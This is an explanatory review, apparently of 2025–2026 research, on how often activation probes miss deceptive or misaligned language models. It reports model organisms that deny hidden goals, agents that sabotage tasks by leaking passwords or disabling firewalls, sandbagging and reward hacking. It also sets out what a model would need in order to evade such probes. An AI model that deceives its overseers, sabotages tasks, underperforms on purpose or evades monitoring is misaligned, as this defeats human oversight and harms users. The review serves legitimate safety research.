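# How Often Activation Monitors Miss Misaligned Models, Given the Model's Capability and Situational Awareness

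## What is an activation monitor, and how much does its silence show?

An activation monitor is a detector that reads a language model's internal state while the model works and scores some property of that work, such as whether the model is lying. If the score passes a set level, the monitor raises a flag. Developers already use these monitors to catch people who misuse a model. Researchers hope to use them for the harder task of detecting misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend and may hide those goals. Usually the monitor raises no flag, and how reassuring that is depends on how often it would miss a misaligned model.

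Most monitors in use today read text rather than activations. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that it is now common for a second language model to review an AI agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. It also finds that many of the properties that make this kind of oversight work are weakening. Some lies also leave no trace in the text. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can test detectors on them. Both models denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the written reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, yet a detector that read the models' activations still told the two models apart almost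 perfectly.

### From activations to a flag

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes a long list of numbers for it, called activations. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, so it produces 40,000 of these lists for a 500-token answer. The lists carry a great deal of information about what the model is computing, but people cannot interpret the raw numbers, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

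The most common way to extract information from activations is with a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled activations. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They used pairs of prompts from a dataset that Zou and colleagues built in 2023. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether they told the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person. After both prompts they inserted the same true statement as the model's reply, for instance that the blue whale is the largest animal on earth. Because the replies are identical, any difference in the activations should come from the instruction. They recorded the activations at layer 22 for each token of the statement except the last five, so that the sentence could still have ended truthfully or falsely. Each token's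 activations form a list of numbers, which they labelled "honest" or "deceptive". They then fitted a logistic regression, which finds a weight for each number in the list so that the weighted sum is high for deceptive examples and low for honest ones.

If x is the list of activations for one token, w the list of weights and b a constant, the probe's score for that token is

s = w · x + b.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored a whole response by averaging s over its tokens. They then applied the probe to situations quite unlike the training pairs, such as a simulated trading assistant that hides its use of inside information. The training data contained no actual lies, so the method works only if the pattern that separates pretended honesty from pretended dishonesty also appears when the model really deceives someone.

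A probe that has found the right pattern can still miss deception. In one role-play, a student invents a family emergency to excuse a late essay. The probe scored the invention as deceptive and the apology around it as honest, and the average fell just below the threshold for a flag. Newer designs also output a number, but they try to avoid this dilution. The monitor in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), built at the company Reflection AI, gives a new score at every token and keeps a running memory of the conversation. One of the probes in *Telling FIBS* is a small neural network that looks across six layers and many tokens at once.

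The monitor flags a case if its score is above a threshold and otherwise stays silent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had Llama answer ordinary requests unrelated to deception, then set the threshold so that 99% of those answers scored below it. A lower threshold catches more lies but raises more false alarms.

### Error rates

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 cases are guilty. A case might be one response or one whole model; the arithmetic is the same.

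| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Innocent | 9 | 891 | 900 |

The miss rate, β, is the share of guilty cases that the monitor fails to flag, here 5 in 100, or 5%. Many papers instead give its complement, recall, which here is 95%. The false-positive rate, α, is the share of innocent cases that the monitor flags, here 9 in 900, or 1%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of guilty cases flagged and the share of innocent cases passed, so (95% + 99%) / 2 = 97%. It keeps a monitor from scoring well just because most cases are innocent. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 900 of these 1,000 cases, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

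Papers also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen guilty case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. It is 0.5 for a monitor that scores cases at random and 1 for one that ranks every guilty case above every innocent one. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it can't be calculated from a table of this kind.

A probe with a high AUROC can still have a high miss rate. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents under pressure, includes a probe for falsified statements with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%, a miss rate of about 81%. AUROC summarizes how well a probe ranks cases across all possible thresholds, most of which would produce far too many false alarms to use. A working monitor needs a strict threshold, and in that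 range a small change can make it miss most of the cases it should catch.

A threshold set on one kind of text can also work poorly on another. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested a version of the Llama-style probe on models trained to lie and found a median AUROC of 0.75 but a median balanced accuracy of 0.52. The probe's scores partly separated lies from honest answers, but with a threshold set on neutral chat, it classified them barely better than chance. False-positive rates also vary with the text. The probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues calibrated to flag 1% of everyday answers often flagged honest answers when the scenario involved deception. A figure for β should therefore be reported with its α and a description of the guilty and innocent cases the researchers counted.

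### Watching actions and auditing models

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes between auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Activation monitors can help with both auditing and monitoring, but the two uses have different requirements for the miss rate.

A deployed monitor has to classify huge numbers of individual requests or actions quickly. Probes suit this because the model has already computed the activations, so the only extra computation is the probe itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google DeepMind to use probes in public versions of Gemini to detect attempted cyberattacks. The paper also studies a cascade in which a language model rechecks cases where the probe's score is inconclusive. Cases with very low probe scores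 are never rechecked, so the cascade misses any harmful case that the probe scores that low. Alfano and colleagues report that their monitor catches 93.1% of harmful stretches of agent conversations, with a threshold set to flag at most 5% of benign ones. Both systems mainly guard against malicious users, who can change the prompt but can't directly control the activations.

An audit assesses the model as a whole. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into sentences. The tool revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for lie detectors in audits. A detector could usefully add to other evidence or, more ambitiously, support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with probability at least 95%", on which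 a developer could base a safety argument. They judge the more ambitious use well out of reach of current methods.

How much a long run of clean results shows depends on whether the monitor's misses are independent. If it misses half of all bad actions and each miss is independent, it will miss five in a row only about 3% of the time, so a misaligned model that keeps misbehaving should soon be caught. But if the monitor misses a lie because of something stable in the model, such as an unusual way of representing deception or a working method of hiding it, the next lie will probably get through for the same reason. A long clean record can then be little better evidence than a single clean result. False alarms also accumulate over many actions. At α = 1%, an innocent model has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 100 independent actions.

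### What silence is worth

Suppose a developer thinks, before running the monitor, that a new model has a prior probability π of 10% of being misaligned. The table above shows this case for 1,000 models, of which 100 are misaligned. The monitor stays silent on 896 models, and 5 of those are misaligned, so a model has a 5 in 896 chance of being misaligned if the monitor stays silent, or about 0.6%. If the monitor instead misses half of the misaligned models, it stays silent on 50 of them and on the same 891 models that are not misaligned. The chance is then 50 in 941, or about 5.3%.

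Bayes' rule puts this in general form:

P(misaligned | silent) = πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)(1 − α)).

The top line is the share of all models that are misaligned and missed. The bottom line adds the share that are innocent and rightly passed. Dividing the probability of misalignment by the probability of innocence gives the odds version, which is more revealing:

odds after silence = odds before × β / (1 − α).

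When a monitor stays silent, the odds of misalignment are multiplied by the likelihood ratio β / (1 − α). This ratio doesn't depend on π, so people who disagree about π can still agree on how much silence should change their odds. If α is 1%, silence divides the odds by about 20 when the miss rate is 5%, but only by about 2 when it is 50%.

The false-positive rate α has little effect on this ratio. Raising α from 1% to 10% while keeping β at 5% only increases the ratio from 0.051 to 0.056, whereas raising β from 5% to 50% increases it tenfold. When α is 1% and β is 99%, the ratio is 1, and silence carries no information because the monitor passes misaligned and aligned models equally often. If the developer who started at 10% doesn't know β, the probability of misalignment after silence could be anywhere from zero to just over 10%.

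How low the miss rate β must be depends on π, the probability of misalignment before the monitor is run. Suppose a developer wants to be at least 95% confident that a model is not misaligned after the monitor raises no alarm. If π = 10%, the miss rate can be as high as about 47%, but if π = 50%, it can be at most about 5%. A weak monitor can therefore be enough for a model that already looks safe, while the models people have most reason to worry about need a much better one.

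### What the miss rate takes for granted

The β in Bayes' rule is the miss rate on the kind of misaligned model that the developer might have. Researchers can measure a baseline miss rate, β₀, which is how often the monitor misses a misaligned model that does nothing to affect the monitor's reading. Using β₀ in place of β assumes that the model is not evading the monitor. Deliberate evasion has three requirements, and for each one there is a corresponding assumption that the model lacks it.

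A model must first suspect that someone is reading its activations, or it has no reason to disguise them. It might suspect this even without a warning, for example by inferring from its training data that developers use probes.

A model can believe that some detector exists without knowing what property it scores or which features of the activations raise the score. Such a model might push its activations in a direction that the probe ignores, or even in one that raises the score.

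The last is activation control, the ability to change its own activations in an intended direction while its text stays the same. The text must stay the same because any model can change its activations by writing something else. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) raises this problem with an earlier experiment in which models appeared to move a probe's reading on request. A model asked to score high on a "moral" probe could write a sentence about being kind. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) describes two possible routes to real control. The model might use some access to its own activations to choose its sentences, or it might change how it processes a sentence, regardless of who wrote it. A particular lie fixes most of the words, so a model telling it would have to rely mainly on the second route.

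A model that lacks any one of the three cannot deliberately evade the monitor, so the baseline rate applies to it. But the usual tests cannot show which of the three a misaligned model would lack, because the models they use have no reason to attempt evasion. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that the models they tested could not yet manage the sophisticated deception that ultimately worries them, and that a reader of the full transcript could generally spot the lies. Half of Cooney and colleagues' lying prompts told the model to keep up its story when challenged, but this asked it to deny more firmly, not to change its activations. They list the lack of adversarial pressure on the detectors as a limitation. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that human users had adapted to their target, but the model itself was not adapting and had no stake in the outcome.

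A probe could have a miss rate of β₀ = 5% in every such test and still miss nearly every model that meets all three requirements. For such a model, the developer who lowered their estimate from 10% to 0.6% should have left it at 10%.

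## How often do activation monitors miss models that are not trying to evade them?

Researchers have measured the baseline miss rate, β₀, on models instructed to lie, models trained to lie and AI agents instructed to commit sabotage. None of these models tried to disguise its activations, yet the measured rates range from 1% to 98%. Much of the spread comes from how the researchers chose the threshold and which lies they counted.

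### An early result and its correction

In an encouraging early result, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that their linear probe missed 1–5% of deceptive responses from Llama-3.3-70B, at a false-positive rate of 1% on ordinary chat. Some of these responses came from role-plays in which a character had a reason to lie. Others came from the insider-trading assistant, which had to report its trade to its manager or answer the manager's direct questions about it. The rest came from a test in which the system prompt told the model to sandbag, or underperform on purpose, on questions about dangerous knowledge.

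The test was easier than those numbers suggest. The researchers left out responses that their grader, GPT-4o, had marked as ambiguous, including 84 of the 371 role-plays and 324 of the 1,329 trading reports, and they acknowledge that this may make the probe look better than it is. The probe also tends to flag even honest answers in conversations about deception, which helps it here because the innocent cases were everyday chat, and almost everything in the test scenarios looks suspicious by comparison. The results also depended heavily on which layer's activations the probe read. Two layers later, it still separated honest from deceptive responses fairly well, but at the 1% threshold it caught almost none of the insider-trading lies.

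Cooney and colleagues later rebuilt the probe and could match the published performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The threshold was meant to be the score that 99% of ordinary answers fall below, but the code used the score that 99% of all the tokens in those answers fall below. It then compared each test response's average score with this token-level threshold.

The two thresholds can differ because long answers dominate a pool of tokens. Suppose 98 ordinary answers have 200 tokens each, and two unusual ones have five tokens each and score high on every token. The unusual answers push up a threshold set on answers because they are 2% of the answers, but they barely affect a threshold set on tokens because they contain only 0.05% of the tokens.

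With the corrected threshold, the share of deceptive role-plays that the probe caught fell from 96% to 73.2%, so the miss rate rose from 4% to about 27%. Cooney and colleagues give a corrected figure only for the role-plays. At the higher miss rate, the absence of a flag divides the odds of deception by less than 4, instead of about 25. The drop in the share caught also shows that the old threshold was too low, so the probe had been flagging more than 1% of ordinary answers.

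### Instructed lies and trained lies

In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues published a much broader test of 31 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models had from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. The researchers asked each model trivia questions and kept the ones it answered correctly. They then asked those questions again with one of 64 system prompts encouraging honesty or one of 64 encouraging lying, producing about 5,000 responses to score.

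They compared a version of the Llama probe with a probe called Did-You-Lie, which follows each response with the question "did you lie in the last message?" and reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer. They trained Did-You-Lie on models that had lied about which country a city is in and then either confessed or kept up the lie. For comparison, they tested a language model that reads the written reasoning and a classifier that uses the model's answers to unrelated questions.

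All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, as measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The Spearman correlation between capability and detector accuracy, which is 1 when the two rank the models identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated, was between 0.41 and 0.71 for the four detectors. Individual models often departed from the trend. The Llama-style probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.64 on the small Qwen3-4B and 0.95 on Qwen3.5-27B, but 0.84 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the set. It had the same accuracy on Llama-3.3-70B, one of the least capable.

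Balanced accuracy does not give the miss rate directly, but it does limit it. Because balanced accuracy is the mean of 1 − β and 1 − α,

α + β = 2 × (1 − balanced accuracy).

The Llama-style probe's median balanced accuracy on these instructed lies was 0.84, so its miss rate and false positive rate on the median model add up to 32%. It therefore missed at most 32% of that model's lies, or about 31% if its false positive rate was the intended 1%.

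The same researchers also trained 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One kind silently assumes that the user is a woman. Another answers maths questions wrongly in English but correctly in other languages, and another invents citations when users ask about AI safety. Each organism discusses its hidden behaviour in its written reasoning but denies it in its reply. To make each organism, the researchers described its behaviour in a system prompt and collected the base model's responses. They then lightly edited the responses and fine-tuned the base model on them with the prompt removed, so that it showed the behaviour without being prompted to.

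When the researchers asked the organisms about their hidden behaviour, both probes did much worse than on instructed lies from the same base models. The Llama-style probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and Did-You-Lie's fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The researchers had trained a new probe for each organism, so the drop did not come from using a probe made for a different model.

To find the cause, the researchers instructed the base model to assume the user's gender and deny doing so. The Llama-style probe still did no better than chance, so it seems unable to recognise this kind of lie. Did-You-Lie reached 0.85 on the instructed version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the organisms. The language model that read the written reasoning did best on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only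 the lies in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

### Larger probes and more training data

The best results so far come from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who released FIBS in October 2026. FIBS is a dataset of 163,016 transcripts for training probes. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that contradicts information the model has, usually from earlier in the same conversation. In a typical example, an assistant gives a false answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the assistant replies "Yes". About 0.7% of the labels are wrong, according to a check by another language model.

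The researchers trained four kinds of probe on this data, each reading six layers of the model:

- a set of linear probes, one per layer, whose scores they average
- the same arrangement with a small neural network at each layer
- an "early-fusion covariance" (EFC) probe, which summarises how activations vary together over the last exchange
- an "axial" probe, a small transformer that looks across both tokens and layers.

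On the largest Qwen3.5 model, the linear set has about 25,000 parameters and the axial probe has about 7.3 million. For most tests, the researchers add a follow-up question and take the difference between the probe's scores when the model's answer is "Yes" and when it is "No". This cancels out anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

Their main test used SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out an ordinary task for a user. In half of the runs, the system prompt also includes an instruction to complete a hidden side task. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to repay friends after a holiday, and the agent also schedules a payment of 5,000 to someone else. The researchers counted every step from the first act of sabotage onwards as guilty. They counted all earlier steps, and all steps in honest runs, as innocent. Many of the innocent steps therefore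 come from agents that have received the side-task instruction, so a probe can't do well just by detecting that instruction.

The best AUROC was 0.987. On BashArena, where agents do system-administration tasks and may also disable a firewall or leak passwords, the EFC probe missed 27% of guilty steps on the largest Qwen3.5 model (397 billion parameters) at a 1% false-positive rate. It missed 34% on Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 8% on Kimi K3. As a monitor, Kimi K3 read the Qwen agent's actions without its reasoning and caught 25 to 28 percentage points fewer guilty steps than the probe.

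Monitors in real use may have higher miss rates than these. The researchers set each threshold using the innocent steps from the test, whereas a developer has to choose one before knowing what the monitor will see. The best design also varied from model to model. On SHADE-Arena, the EFC probe caught 64.5% of guilty steps on Kimi K3, while the linear set caught 16.4%. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear set did best, catching 45.6%, while the EFC probe caught 29.1%. A developer who had chosen the EFC probe because it worked well on Qwen would have missed 71% of guilty steps on Nemotron.

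A monitor also has more than one chance to catch a saboteur. Sabotage runs by the largest Qwen model contained about 14 guilty steps on average, so the probe could miss several and still flag the run. But honest runs contained about 31 steps, so if false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per step would produce at least one false alarm in about a quarter of honest runs.

In another test, the researchers did set the threshold in advance, using a separate set of honest transcripts. They asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and kept the questions that a model always answered the same way. They then added a hint that pointed to a different answer, so a model that followed the hint was apparently stating something it didn't believe. On all but the two smallest models, the axial probe caught 53–97% of the false answers and flagged 0–7% of the honest ones. The two simpler designs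 caught at most 42% of the false answers when the reasoning was left out.

### A clean result from the wrong persona

A monitor can miss a misaligned model if the model misbehaves only with some users. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained an organism to promote Bird Labs, an invented computer-chip rental company, to business customers only. One line of the system prompt says whether the user is an "enterprise" or a "free" customer. With enterprise users, the organism recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 conversations about chips and denied having any such goal. With free users, it recommended Bird Labs in none of 159.

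With a threshold meant to flag 2% of honest answers, the axial probe flagged 94% of the organism's denials of its hidden goal to enterprise users, but only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers had trained the organism to behave like the original model with free users, and it wasn't hiding anything from the probe. They suggest that in this role it may "believe" that it has no hidden goal. If so, its denials are true, and the probe is right not to flag them.

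This is still a miss for an auditor who wants to know whether the whole model is safe. An auditor who only posed as a free customer would see clean results from a model that manipulates its business customers. With a 98% miss rate and 2% false positives, those results are no evidence of safety. Repeating the question wouldn't help, because the model would stay in the same role.

Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that ambitious audits before release need a better understanding of these personas. A monitor that runs during deployment also covers conversations with enterprise customers, so it can catch the behaviour when it occurs, though by then the model is already in use.

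### Why two studies of the same organisms disagree

Seven of the organisms that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested came from Cooney and colleagues, who found that probes lost much of their accuracy on them. Hollinsworth and colleagues, however, call their own probes "highly effective" in the same setting.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Cooney and colleagues emphasise balanced accuracy, on which their better probe, Did-You-Lie, scored 0.65. Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasise AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. When they compared Did-You-Lie with their own axial probe on AUROC, the medians were 0.75 and 0.94. The axial probe still did better, but by less than comparing 0.65 with 0.94 suggests.

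With a strict threshold, the results look more alike. At a false-positive rate of at most 2%, the axial probe missed a median of 60% of the organisms' lies about their hidden goals. That is a balanced accuracy of about 0.69, not far above the 0.65 that Cooney and colleagues found. The comparison is rough, because the questions differed and the median includes the Bird Labs organism.

The thresholds also came from different data. Cooney and colleagues set theirs on everyday chat, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues set a separate threshold for each organism, using its honest denials of goals it didn't have. The second method would be hard to copy in a real audit, because an auditor who doesn't know a model's goals can't be sure which of its denials are honest.

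Probe design explains much of the remaining gap in AUROC. When Hollinsworth and colleagues used linear probes that each read a single layer, the median AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. They estimate that the axial probe's design accounts for at least 0.09, and possibly all, of its 0.19 lead over Did-You-Lie. They have not separated the effects of the other differences, such as training data. More varied training data alone may not improve a simple probe. When Cooney and colleagues trained their Llama-style probe on a wider range of examples, its median balanced accuracy on instructed lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

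Both groups tested only lies in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden goal. This makes it more likely that the model knew it was lying, although whether such model organisms really hold the beliefs they lie about is still disputed. It also makes the lies easier for the probes to detect, because a model that has just written down what it is hiding probably has that information in its activations. Lies without such reasoning could be harder to catch.

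Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a much simpler method. They asked each organism "Did you respond truthfully?" and measured the probability it assigned to admitting the lie, even if it would have denied lying. This caught a median of 39% of the lies, almost the same as the axial probe did. An "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, caught 43%.

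The medians are similar, but the results vary widely between organisms. For the organism that assumes the user is a woman, the oracle caught 92% of lies and the probe caught 48%, so the activations contained evidence that the probe failed to use. For the organism that gives wrong maths answers, none of the methods caught more than 6%. The probe's AUROC on that organism rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of it giving a wrong answer. The researchers suspect that, without the example, the organism doesn't necessarily believe that it has the hidden goal when it denies it.

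### Sandbagging and reward hacking

AISI's sandbagging experiments show the same difficulty with thresholds. *White Box Control at UK AISI* (Bloom and Cooney) presents early results from models instructed to underperform. The team counted a wrong answer as sandbagging if the model had got the question right without the instruction. A linear probe did very well on simple tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model.

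The team then tested a probe on Llama-3.3-70B in hacking exercises where an agent has to find hidden text. The probe caught 88% of the sandbagging runs at a false-positive rate of 2%. It missed two of only 17 such runs, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 36%. Some false alarms were understandable. For example, the probe reacted when an honest agent had failed many times and was writing code it knew would probably not work.

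The harder task only partly explains the weaker result, because the probe's scores also changed on simple multiple-choice questions. On the 70B model, the scores still separated sandbagging from honest answers perfectly, but the two groups were closer together and had both shifted, so a threshold of zero no longer fell between them. Bloom and Cooney suggest that larger models may represent related ideas more separately, in which case a probe trained on loosely related examples could pick up the wrong idea.

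The team also fine-tuned models to sandbag, and the probe's performance depended on how the models had learned to do it. The probe worked well on a model that underperformed only after a trigger phrase and had learned to do so from the responses of a model instructed to sandbag. It worked less well on models that had learned to copy the answers of a much weaker model. These models may never work out the right answer and then decide to give a wrong one, so the probe may have little deception to detect.

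Reward hacking is a more natural test, because models do it without being told to misbehave. It means getting a high score on a task through a shortcut the designers didn't intend. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) found it in 50–96% of runs by Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three benchmarks for AI agents. For instance, the models reasoned about hidden tests or copied a solution from memory when told to work it out.

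The researchers looked for a sign of this by comparing average activations over simple code examples. They found a direction in the activations that also responded strongly to ordinary text about gaming a measure, such as a passage on manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests. That suggests the direction reflects a general idea of cheating and not just some feature of the code. Goodfire says its probes also catch reward hacking that language models miss when they read the written reasoning, but the company sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in this result. Catching extra cases also doesn't establish a miss rate, because hacks that both monitors miss may never be counted.

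### Baseline miss rates by setting

The table gives the miss rates for models that were not trying to evade a probe. Where a study reports only balanced accuracy, the table gives the highest miss rate consistent with it.

| Setting | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played lies, Llama-3.3-70B | 1% of ordinary chat | 27% (4% before correction) | Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues; correction by Cooney and colleagues |
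| Instructed lies about trivia, median of 31 models | Target of 1% of ordinary chat | At most 32% | Cooney and colleagues |
| Trained organisms, median | Target of 1% of ordinary chat | At most 70% or 96%, depending on the probe | Cooney and colleagues |
| Trained organisms, denials of a hidden goal | At most 2% of each organism's honest answers | Median 60%, range 6–95% | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
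| Bird Labs organism with free users | 2% of honest answers | 98% | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
| False answers after a hint, all but the two smallest models | 0–7% of honest answers | 3–47% | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
| Sabotage steps in SHADE-Arena, largest model of each family, best probe for each | 1% of innocent steps | 27–54% | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
| Sabotage steps in BashArena, same models, EFC probe | 1% of innocent steps | 8–34% | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
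| Instructed sandbagging on hacking exercises, Llama-3.3-70B | 2% of honest runs | 12% (2 of 17) | Bloom and Cooney |

For someone auditing a model for hidden goals, the median miss rate of 60% is probably the most relevant figure. If the auditor starts with a 10% estimate that the model has such a goal, one denial that the monitor doesn't flag lowers it only to about 6.4%. For someone monitoring agents for sabotage, a miss rate of roughly a quarter to a half per step is a reasonable starting point, if the threshold works as well in deployment as it did in the test.

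### Does the baseline miss rate fall as models become more capable?

For instructed lies and sabotage, the miss rate falls sharply at first as models get larger. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on SHADE-Arena at a 1% false-positive rate. On the smallest Qwen3.5 model they tested, which has 2 billion parameters, the best probe missed 86% of guilty steps. It missed about 25% on the 27-billion-parameter model, and the rate then stayed almost level, at 25% for 122 billion parameters and 27% for 397 billion. In the Nemotron-3 family, the miss rate fell from 77% on the smallest model to 61% and then 54% on the larger ones.

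One explanation is that a model has to keep track of the truth to lie well. A weak model may lose track of what is true, or of whether it is following the user's request, and then its activations may not differ clearly between a lie and a mistake. A stronger model is more likely to represent both the correct answer and the fact that it is saying something else. Cooney and colleagues take their results on instructed lies as some evidence that these representations become easier to read as models improve. In the experiment with misleading hints, almost all false answers from Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters could also be detected from the probabilities the models assigned to admitting them, while detection worked much less well on the smallest.

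Some of the trend may come from the tests themselves. The smallest Qwen model completed the hidden side task in only 5.6% of its sabotage runs, compared with at least 53% for the larger Qwen models. Some of its "guilty" steps may have been muddled attempts with little intent, which would make the probe look worse than it was. More capable models probably also follow an instruction to lie more consistently, which gives the probe clearer examples to detect.

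The AISI results seem to show the opposite trend, since the probe did worse on the 70B Llama model than on the 8B one. But that comparison covers only two models, and in the hacking exercises the team also changed the task and the instructions. Cooney and colleagues point out that such comparisons can't separate capability from other differences between models. Their own test of 31 models is better evidence of a general trend, although it doesn't guarantee that a particular probe will work on the next model. On Kimi K3, the set of linear probes missed 84% of guilty steps in SHADE-Arena, and a more complex design reduced that to 36%.

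It is also unclear whether the trend extends to lies that a model has learned through training, which are closer to what an auditor of a misaligned model would face. Every model organism in the two studies of hidden goals had 27 billion parameters, so neither could test whether such lies become easier to detect in larger models. Even if they do, a more capable model could also be better at evading the probe.

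## Does a miss rate measured in tests hold for a model that is really misaligned?

Researchers measured most of the baseline miss rates on models they had prompted or trained to misbehave. The greater danger is a capable model that picked up a hidden goal during ordinary training and lies to protect it. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers have no such models to test a detector on. Applying a measured miss rate to one is therefore an extrapolation, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

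### Labelling a lie takes knowledge of the belief behind it

To measure a miss rate, researchers need examples in which they know the model is being deceptive. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false, so they need to know what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive.

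Their concern is strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They distinguish it from other kinds of deception with four examples. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. An opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog may have learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner then believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude, and would play differently against a different opponent. Only the poker player is deceiving strategically, but an observer who sees the dog whine once may be unable to rule out that it is too. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it is probably repeating a habit. Researchers can likewise vary a model's situation slightly and check whether its false statements change as its supposed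 beliefs would predict.

Role-play is another problem for these tests, because a model that says false things in character isn't lying. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply assured the president that everything was secure, but it also included stage directions for the model's own posture and voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The question itself may have prompted that guess, so the answer doesn't prove that the model treated the scene as fiction during the role-play. Smith and colleagues also doubt whether the insider-trading test that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used elicits real lies or only role-play.

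A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. Gemini's claim to be Qwen may have been sincere, in which case a detector should not flag the claim.

Researchers can't establish that a model is lying just by asking what it believes, because a model that is keeping up a lie will give a false answer again. They can label the lie only if the model reveals its belief somewhere, perhaps in its written reasoning, in another conversation or through its actions. Cooney and colleagues call this a form of circularity, because proving the belief is already a kind of lie detection. A set of test lies can therefore include only lies that some method has exposed. It would exclude a model that hid its belief everywhere, which is the kind of model a developer most needs a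 monitor to catch.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem and find all of them useful but none sufficient. Researchers could look for statements the model knows are false and ignore its intent, but they would still have to establish what it knows. If they take their labels from the model's written reasoning, they will count any deception it doesn't reveal there as honest, and they won't be able to tell whether a detector responds to deception or only to words about it. Natural misbehaviour, such as reward hacking, gives them actions to judge, but it usually has more than one plausible explanation. They could also train a detector on simple lies and hope it works on strategic ones. It may, but they can't test that without examples of strategic lies.

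### A held belief or a trained reflex

When researchers train a model to have a secret, they know what behaviour they trained, but not whether the model is lying when it shows that behaviour. The organisms that deny knowing the user's gender are an example. Suppose one treats the user as a woman but, when asked, says it has no information about the user's gender. It may believe that the user is a woman and be hiding this. Or it may have learned two unconnected habits, using feminine forms and denying that it knows the user's gender. In that case the denial is automatic, and the activations may contain no trace of a lie.

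To tell these apart, Cooney and colleagues gave their organisms tasks unlike those in training, where the user's gender mattered but wasn't mentioned in the question. In one, the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, in which the verb and adjective endings depend on the speaker's gender. The organism used the feminine endings, and its written reasoning said this was because of the user's gender.

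Across such tasks, the organisms built on Qwen 3.5 acted on the gender they had learned in 60% of cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. Even a model that firmly held the belief wouldn't reach 100%, because many of the tasks have good answers that don't depend on gender. Older organisms from other groups did worse. One that was supposed to think the user was a woman assumed a man 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of public organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were meant to be lying about. The evidence for their own organisms isn't conclusive either, because they trained them on examples that included written reasoning, so the reasoning could itself be a learned pattern.

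Reflexes among the test cases can make a probe look worse than it is. If a probe misses 60 of 100 supposed lies, but 40 of the 100 are reflexes it cannot detect, then it misses only 20 of the 60 real lies, a miss rate of 33% rather than 60%. Tests can also make a probe look better than it is. A probe might detect a habit that many trained model organisms share, score well on them, and then miss a model that deceives for reasons of its own.

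### From a miss rate to a claim about a model

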